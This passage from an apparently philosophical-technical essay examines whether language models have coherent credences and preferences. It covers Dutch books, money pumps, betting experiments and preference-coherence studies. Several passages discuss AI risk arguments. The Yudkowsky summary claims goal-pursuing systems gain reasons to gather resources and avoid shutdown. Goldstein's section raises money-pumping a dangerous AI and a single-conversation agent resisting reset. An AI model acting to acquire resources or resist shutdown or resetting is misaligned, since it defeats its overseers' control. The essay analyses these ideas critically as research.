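A flexible statistical model can find patterns in almost any data, so a harder test is whether the patterns hold in new settings. Smolin and Wilder estimated the relationships from two domains and two ways of describing a decision, then predicted decisions in the third domain, described in a third way. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable AI models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

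For the best models, the single numerical probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive success of all the outputs combined. This is good evidence that their stated probabilities are connected to their choices. It doesn't show that stating a number influences a choice, because the researchers asked for the two separately. Both could depend on the same assessment of the evidence.

The hidden number also did well on the first of the two tests from the medical study. After accounting for it, Smolin and Wilder found that the choices of highly capable models carried little further information about the true outcome. But they had inferred the number partly from those choices, which makes the test easier to pass.

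### Bets at stated odds

A model's stated probabilities can predict its choices even when the two seem incompatible. Suppose a model is offered a bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. It always accepts when it gives the event more than a 70 percent chance, and always refuses when it gives less. If it gives the event 60 percent, it refuses, even though the bet is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average.

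Smolin and Wilder looked for this pattern by describing equivalent decisions in three ways. In one set, they told the model to say "yes" if the probability was at least 20 percent, that a missed case would be four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that would win 4 points or lose 1. Someone who cares only about the average result should say "yes" above 20 percent in all three. The researchers also tested cut-offs of 33.3, 10 and 5 percent. They then estimated each model's implicit cut-off, the probability at which it was equally likely to say "yes" or "no".

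Weaker models had different cut-offs for equivalent decisions, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. The paper plots these results for three models. In the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences largely disappeared, and the cut-offs were closest to the instructed ones. Risk aversion could explain some of the refused bets. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities.

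This reading is generous, because Ramsey considered it absurd for choices to depend on how the options are presented, and by that standard the weaker models are inconsistent even where one hidden number predicts their choices. But the inconsistency may come from how they turn beliefs into decisions rather than from the beliefs themselves.

### Acting on mistaken confidence

A model's choices can also follow its stated probabilities when those probabilities are badly wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it could solve half of them. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model stated its chance of success. The researchers ran 512 series with models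 from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off.

All the models overestimated their chances of success, and kept doing so after repeated failures. But nearly all their decisions fitted a simple rule of accepting a contract if the stated chance of success was above a cut-off, which could depend on how much the model had earned so far. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, and did badly because those estimates were too high.

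They also used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued money. A model with a cut-off of 0.7 is indifferent at exactly 0.7, so 0.7 times the value it places on gaining a dollar must equal 0.3 times the value it places on not losing one. Losing a dollar therefore matters about 2.3 times as much to it as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk and preferred more money to less. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 implies the preference for more money, so that result is not further evidence of rationality.

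The main evidence, that the models kept to their cut-offs, also has limits. A model that accepts every contract is consistent with any cut-off below its lowest stated probability. And the models gave the probability and the decision in response to the same message, so they could have adjusted one to match the other.

Experience helped some models more than others. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers and making a profit, although its stated probabilities had fallen only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models without extended reasoning answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Here too, the models' confidence matched their decisions better than it matched whether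 their answers were correct.

### Choices that contradict the stated numbers

Other experiments found a much weaker connection. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence about questions from a forecasting website. They then told each model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 60 percent chance, for example, should bet against it if the market's probability is 80 percent. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

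Most of the models could do the arithmetic, since they bet correctly on a fair coin when the market offered the wrong odds. The market's probability is itself evidence, but it can't easily justify the errors. If a model says 60 percent and the market says 80, the model might have reason to move towards 80, but not past it. The bets were also fairly consistent. About 90 percent went the same way when the researchers changed the goal the model was supposed to maximise, so something steady other than the stated confidence was guiding them. One possibility is that the models backed the outcome they considered more likely, whatever the price.

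In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could answer or abstain, and wrong answers carried a penalty. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to which answers were right, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalty was so high that they should have abstained.

These results may be consistent with those of Smolin and Wilder, who also found a weak connection in weaker models. But the two betting experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from easier decisions.

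In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separately measure two ways a stated probability can fail to guide a choice. In one case, a model must decide whether to offer a student support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. If the model gives a 30 percent chance but withholds support, it has misapplied the costs. The other failure is to give 30 percent when asked only about the student but 5 percent when the prompt includes the costs, which have no bearing on whether the student will drop out.

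When six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5 and 8 percent of decisions in three of the models, but did not generally stop the shifts.

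The researchers then fine-tuned the models to repeat their original probabilities and choose accordingly, which reduced both faults. The models learned to apply the costs almost as well in new subjects as in familiar ones, but did worse when the costs were described in an unfamiliar way. The training used each model's own probabilities rather than the actual outcomes, so it taught the models to act on their probabilities but did not make those probabilities more accurate.

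### Predicting behaviour as a standard

These experiments suggest that, instead of using non-exploitability as the standard, we could judge the credences we attribute to a system by how well they predict its behaviour. (Whether successful prediction is enough for real belief depends on one's theory of belief.) Under this standard, consistent percentages count for nothing if they are unconnected to what the system does. The standard also allows for the small conflicts that arise when a person or machine turns a vague opinion into an exact number.

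Its weakness is that predictable behaviour can still be exploitable. Suppose our forecaster, who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, always buys a bet at any price up to its stated probability. These numbers predict its purchases perfectly, but they let a bettor make the usual Dutch book against it. The forecaster loses money because its stated probabilities guide its choices, and it might lose nothing to the same Dutch book if it ignored them when trading.

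The tests of prediction would not detect this problem, because it is a conflict between the probabilities of different events, and all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's outputs concern the same event, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. In the medical study, Yamin and colleagues checked for such conflicts separately, using the law of total probability, as Potash did. The gaps between the models' direct and implied probabilities were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this check. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent can sincerely hold and act on credences that break the probability axioms.

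A researcher could apply both standards by inferring hidden numbers for several related events and then calculating how exploitable those numbers are. But choices often reveal only the order of the hidden numbers. If we squared them all and adjusted the cut-offs to match, they would predict the same decisions. Yet coherent values of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain would become 0.36 and 0.16, which don't add up to 1. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by tying the hidden number to the model's stated probabilities. Bets at known odds provide an independent check, which roughly agrees with that scale for GPT-5.6 Terra. A Dutch book against its hidden numbers would therefore be a real conflict in what it acts on. For a weaker model, whose cut-offs depend on how the researcher describes the decision, the same hidden numbers could be coherent on one scale and exploitable on another.

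## What would incoherence imply about agency and goals?

A Dutch book reveals a conflict between credences. Preferences can also conflict, and either kind of conflict can occur without the other. Someone could have coherent probabilities for tomorrow's weather and still prefer sun to snow, snow to rain, and rain to sun. Someone else could rank the three consistently but give them probabilities that add up to 1.10. Writers on AI have argued that capable systems will be coherent and therefore pursue goals, and that incoherent systems lack beliefs and desires. Both arguments are mainly about preferences, so a Dutch book against a model's forecasts bears on them only indirectly.

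### A money pump

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable given the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent worse off for certain. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent has an apple and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers:

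| Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Quince | 1p |
| Quince | Pear | 2p |
| Pear | Apple | 3p |

The agent has its apple back and is three pence poorer, and the trader can start again. Coherent credences would not prevent the loss, because the agent is never uncertain about anything. An agent can also lose money this way without a trader. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis.

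In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such examples to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Omohundro and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky use them to predict what advanced AI will be like.

### From exploitation to goals

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is one of the best-known statements of this view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

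1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is open to sure losses.
2. Capable AI systems will avoid sure losses.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore behave as expected utility maximisers.
4. Expected utility maximisers pursue goals, and most goals give them reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down.

The argument relies on a theorem from decision theory. An agent behaves as an expected utility maximiser if its preferences meet four conditions:

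- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

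The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that this theorem doesn't imply that an agent that breaks one of the conditions will ever choose a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some available alternative by the agent's own standards. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they restrict only credences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, concerns dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity. To support the first step of the argument, we would need a money pump against every agent that breaks one of the four conditions, and such money pumps rest on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

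### Preferences with gaps

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent cannot rank a holiday against a piano. It isn't indifferent between them, because adding £10 to the holiday would still not make the agent prefer it to the piano. The agent does prefer the holiday with £10 to the holiday alone. If it starts with the holiday and £10, it may be willing to swap them for the piano and then swap the piano for the holiday alone, losing £10 for nothing.

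But the agent's preferences permit these swaps without requiring them. Thornley suggests a rule that avoids the loss: never take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up the holiday with £10, the agent would refuse the holiday alone and keep the piano. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, because the agent doesn't regard the piano as worse than the holiday. Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason ahead. Such an agent avoids dominated strategies, but no utility function represents its preferences. If the piano and the holiday had the same utility, the holiday with £10 would be better than the piano, and the agent has no such preference.

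Yudkowsky replied that he would swap two goods an agent had no preference between in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. Thornley's rule is meant to block such pumps. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of actual behaviour that is "incoherent yet not dominated", a challenge that *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* takes up. Yudkowsky compared Thornley's case to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything.

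The agent with the piano is not much like a rock, since it would pay £5 to add £10 to its holiday. Yudkowsky's challenge is still hard to meet with a single series of choices, because an agent that ends up with the piano has behaved just like one that values the piano more than either holiday. The difference appears only over many situations, where the agent with the gap might sometimes keep the holiday when offered the piano. Thornley accepts that an agent with one gap may be very similar to an expected utility maximiser, but an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently.

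The rule itself also faces an objection, similar to the one Elga raised against agents with interval credences who plan ahead. The agent refuses the holiday alone only because of an offer it once gave up, even though an agent that never had that offer would now face the same options. This may count against the rule as an account of rational choice. But the argument about AI is a prediction, so defending it would require showing that capable systems are unlikely to follow such a rule.

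Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model behaviour, but does not argue the point in detail. He instead finds a gap in the argument at the continuity axiom, for which nobody has produced a money pump. An AI that considers infinite suffering infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. This preference may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The gap at continuity weakens the argument less than Thornley's does, because an agent that violates only continuity could still pursue its goals relentlessly.

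### How strong is the pressure to be coherent?

Even if every incoherent agent is open to a sure loss, capable systems might not remove the risk. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote even though their companies compete in ruthless markets. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the board's preferences form a cycle, so someone could exploit the board with a money pump. Boards still vote this way, presumably because people rarely exploit them like this or because voting has other advantages.

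Removing every preference cycle also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend that effort improving the system's knowledge of finance, which might protect it from much more common ways of losing money. Maximising expected utility can require unmanageable calculations when there are many possible outcomes. And an AI with cyclic preferences may not want its successor to be coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor might pay to trade C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

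Bales also notes that exploitation requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. This is less reassuring for a language model than for a company board, since anyone with access can easily ask the model thousands of questions and look for cycles in its preferences. Andrews reports that language models are vulnerable to money pumps as well as Dutch books.

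According to AI Impacts, a system would correct itself only if it noticed the inconsistency, faced a large enough risk of loss to care, could change its own preferences, and regarded the loss as a reason to change them. An agent with cyclic preferences might instead conclude that losing three pence was fine, since it approved of every trade. Developers could make the changes themselves, but they would probably be trying to give the system the preferences they want, with coherence as a by-product.

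Bales concludes that AI systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This prediction is much weaker than the original but more plausible.

### Coherence without goals

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step of the argument, from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If the agent in the fruit example most values the exact sequence of holding an apple, then a quince, then a pear, then an apple again while paying three pence, it got what it wanted. A robot that twitches on the floor also maximises utility if its utility function ranks that series of twitches highest. So learning only that a system behaves as an expected utility maximiser doesn't rule out any behaviour.

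Shah's point also affects the money pump, because the three pence are a loss only if we assume that the agent cares about fruit and money and not about the sequence of trades. With that assumption, coherence does exclude some behaviour, but the result depends largely on the assumption. Bales makes a similar point about predictions of dangerous behaviour. A coherent system could value every chess game it wins, anywhere and at any time, and so have a reason to acquire resources and keep running. Another coherent system could want only to win today's game and have much less reason to do either.

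*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes what that connection might be. Suppose a creature trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, with no consistent rate. If it becomes coherent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and it is very unlikely to start caring about a particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, just as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who take turns reversing each other's policies. A creature that becomes coherent will therefore usually get better at pursuing what it already wanted.

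This is a good reply to the idea that coherence has nothing to do with goals. But it applies only to systems that already have preferences about the world, and AI Impacts accepts that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

A forecasting program that counts how often it rained on similar past days and reports the frequencies has no such preferences. Its probabilities are coherent, but it would do nothing to cause or prevent rain. Grace's argument doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences for a money pump to exploit. If a bug made its probabilities incoherent, fixing the bug would change the numbers without giving the program a goal.

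Training a forecaster for accuracy can produce accurate answers without producing a system that has accuracy as its goal. A system with that goal might try to influence the events it was forecasting, or to get easier questions. Systems with and without the goal could give the same coherent probabilities, so coherent forecasts are not evidence for or against a system having goals.

### Can an incoherent system have beliefs and desires?

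Goldstein argues in the other direction, from incoherence to doubts about agency. His argument that a language model's probabilities will conflict across separate conversations has a counterpart for choices. Suppose a model is choosing between actions A, B and C, and divides its weight among four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
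| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

Each ranking is consistent, but a model that always gives its most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Bales's board has the same problem, except that it has votes instead of weights. Goldstein considers random sampling even worse, because a model can then contradict itself with only two rankings. In this example, however, sampling produces fewer cycles, because three independent answers form a cycle 28 percent of the time, while the most likely answers always do.

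Goldstein applies this result to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour. On the strictest version, an agent has them only if its choices fit a probability function and a utility function exactly. An agent with cyclic preferences would then have no beliefs or desires. Goldstein rejects this version as too demanding, since people's preferences can be cyclic too.

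That raises the question of why incoherence should count against language models and not against people. Goldstein answers that we can explain human mistakes as departures from a basic tendency to pursue what we want. Some departures are random noise, and others come from specific biases. An organism that maximised utility 95 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random would still have beliefs and desires. But he thinks we can better explain a language model's choices by saying that it produces words according to their probabilities. He concludes that this may be a serious problem for the idea that language models could ever have beliefs and desires.

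But the two explanations can both be true. We could in principle explain a person's choices by their neural activity, and we don't usually think this shows that they want nothing. A model follows its token probabilities whatever answer it gives, so knowing this doesn't by itself help us predict the next answer. If a simple ranking of outcomes predicts a model's choices, an interpretationist has a reason to attribute preferences to it, whatever process produces the words. Goldstein's argument is stronger if no such ranking exists, and he calls for tests of how widespread the failures are.

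Goldstein suggests people might control a dangerous AI by using money pumps to take its resources. But he accepts that a model might avoid this by remembering its earlier trades within a conversation. He also thinks an agent that exists only within one conversation might have more reason to resist being reset, because its successor could form different preferences. Incoherence between conversations therefore does little to guarantee safety.

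### Goals without coherence

We can also imagine a system that clearly has a goal but makes incoherent forecasts. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two roads. The valley road takes 30 minutes if it is dry and 90 if it is flooded, and the hill road always takes 50. The robot assigns a credence of 0.3 to a flood and 0.9 to no flood. It weights each time by its credence and estimates 0.3 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 54 minutes for the valley road, so it takes the hill road. If we make the credences coherent by dividing each by their sum, they become 0.25 and 0.75. The valley road's expected time is then 45 minutes, so the robot chose the wrong road by its own corrected figures.

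But it is still trying to deliver the parcel. If a bridge is closed, it finds another route, and if its battery runs low, it recharges and continues. We can predict all of this from its goal. The conflict between its credences delays it by a few minutes, and in many other decisions it would do no harm. With credences of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, it would estimate 45 minutes for the valley road and correctly choose it.

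Severe incoherence would be different, because if the robot's choices were so inconsistent that it wandered at random, the goal would no longer explain its behavior. Whether incoherence counts against a system having goals therefore depends on how severe it is and whether it affects what the system does. A Dutch book against a system's forecasts does not show that the system lacks goals or would be bad at achieving them.

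### Tests of language models' preferences

The most prominent evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and then fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome. If outcome *x* has mean utility *μₓ* and variance *σₓ²*, the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

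Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ²* + *σᵧ²*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Among the largest models, the chance that preferences over three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if choices were made by coin flip. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, even when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to estimate them, as with the possible winners of an election.

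Two of the tests bear more directly on goals. In one, larger models increasingly valued a situation by how likely it was to lead to a good result, as a person values a means to an end. In the other, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. The results suggest that cycles like Goldstein's are rare on these questions, although a model might not act on the preferences it states.

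Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle. They compared all seven versions with each of thirty other statements, twenty times each, and counted how often the model's preference for the outcome stayed the same or rose with each improvement.

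On average, models passed only 59.5 percent of the time. They were not confused about which versions were better, since they ranked pairs of versions correctly 97 percent of the time. These are some of the pass rates:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
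| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the mid-sized one, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models considerably more coherent, but it made GLM less coherent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about coherence may have been overstated, and that coherence does not simply emerge with scale.

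The test is strict because a drop at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If drops were independent, about an 8 percent chance of one at each step would produce the average pass rate. Most models' preferences rose overall, so a ranking could still predict most of their choices. The test can also be too lenient. A model that chose each statement equally often, regardless of the improvements, would pass every time, much as an uninformative forecaster can avoid every Dutch book. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its preferences changed relatively little as the outcomes improved. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from a lack of sensitivity, though a firm preference for one side would have the same effect.

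Coherence also varies by subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices were highly transitive and that every model preferred more to less. But economically irrelevant features of the choice also affected what the models chose. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, pass rates were lowest on personal freedom and religion, and highest on the survival of people and other species.

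Researchers also disagree about whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a rule that should hold if every outcome has a fixed utility and the same kind of random noise. If a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 90 percent of the time. The models broke this rule in nearly every test. The study argues that a mixture of several rankings, as in Goldstein's example, predicts their choices better. This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, because that model allows more noise for some outcomes than others. For example, an agent might reliably choose £11 over £10 but be erratic when comparing either with an unfamiliar holiday.

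*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports different results for moral choices. No model was transitive in all twelve sets of moral dilemmas, but one ranking fitted the majority choices in most sets, and there was little evidence of a mixture of rankings. Both findings can hold because a single ranking can fit a model's majority choices even if the percentages break the stricter rule. If the model in the last example chose A over C 60 percent of the time, its majority choices would still fit the ranking A, B, C. But no mixture of rankings could produce those percentages, since at least 80 percent of the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

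A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models and predicted new choices with 94 percent average accuracy, but reported a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Rankings may also depend on the model's role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues' rankings survived changes of language and wording, but argues that a model's deployment setting can reshape its preferences. So there is fairly good evidence that many models have roughly consistent preferences within one kind of test, but much less evidence that models pursue these preferences as goals elsewhere.

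### A different kind of incoherence

Another body of work uses "incoherence" in a sense that isn't directly connected to Dutch books or money pumps. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) tests a version of this theory by checking whether AI systems make the same mistakes each time. It divides a model's error into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, how much its answers vary. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

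Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady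 pursuit of a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues' measure, error-incoherence, can give the opposite result to exploitability. A forecaster who always gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain never varies, so its error-incoherence is 0, but a bettor can exploit it every day. Similarly, an agent that always makes the same cyclic choices never varies, though its preferences are incoherent. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.3 and 0.7 for rain, and always gives the matching probability to no rain, has errors due partly to variance, but each pair of answers is coherent. So Hägele and colleagues' results do not contradict Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually made preferences more coherent.

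Higher error-incoherence need not mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 80 to 4 and variance from 20 to 16. Its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 80 percent, although its answers vary less than before. Variance also does not show that a system lacks a goal, since an archer can aim at a target and still scatter arrows around it.
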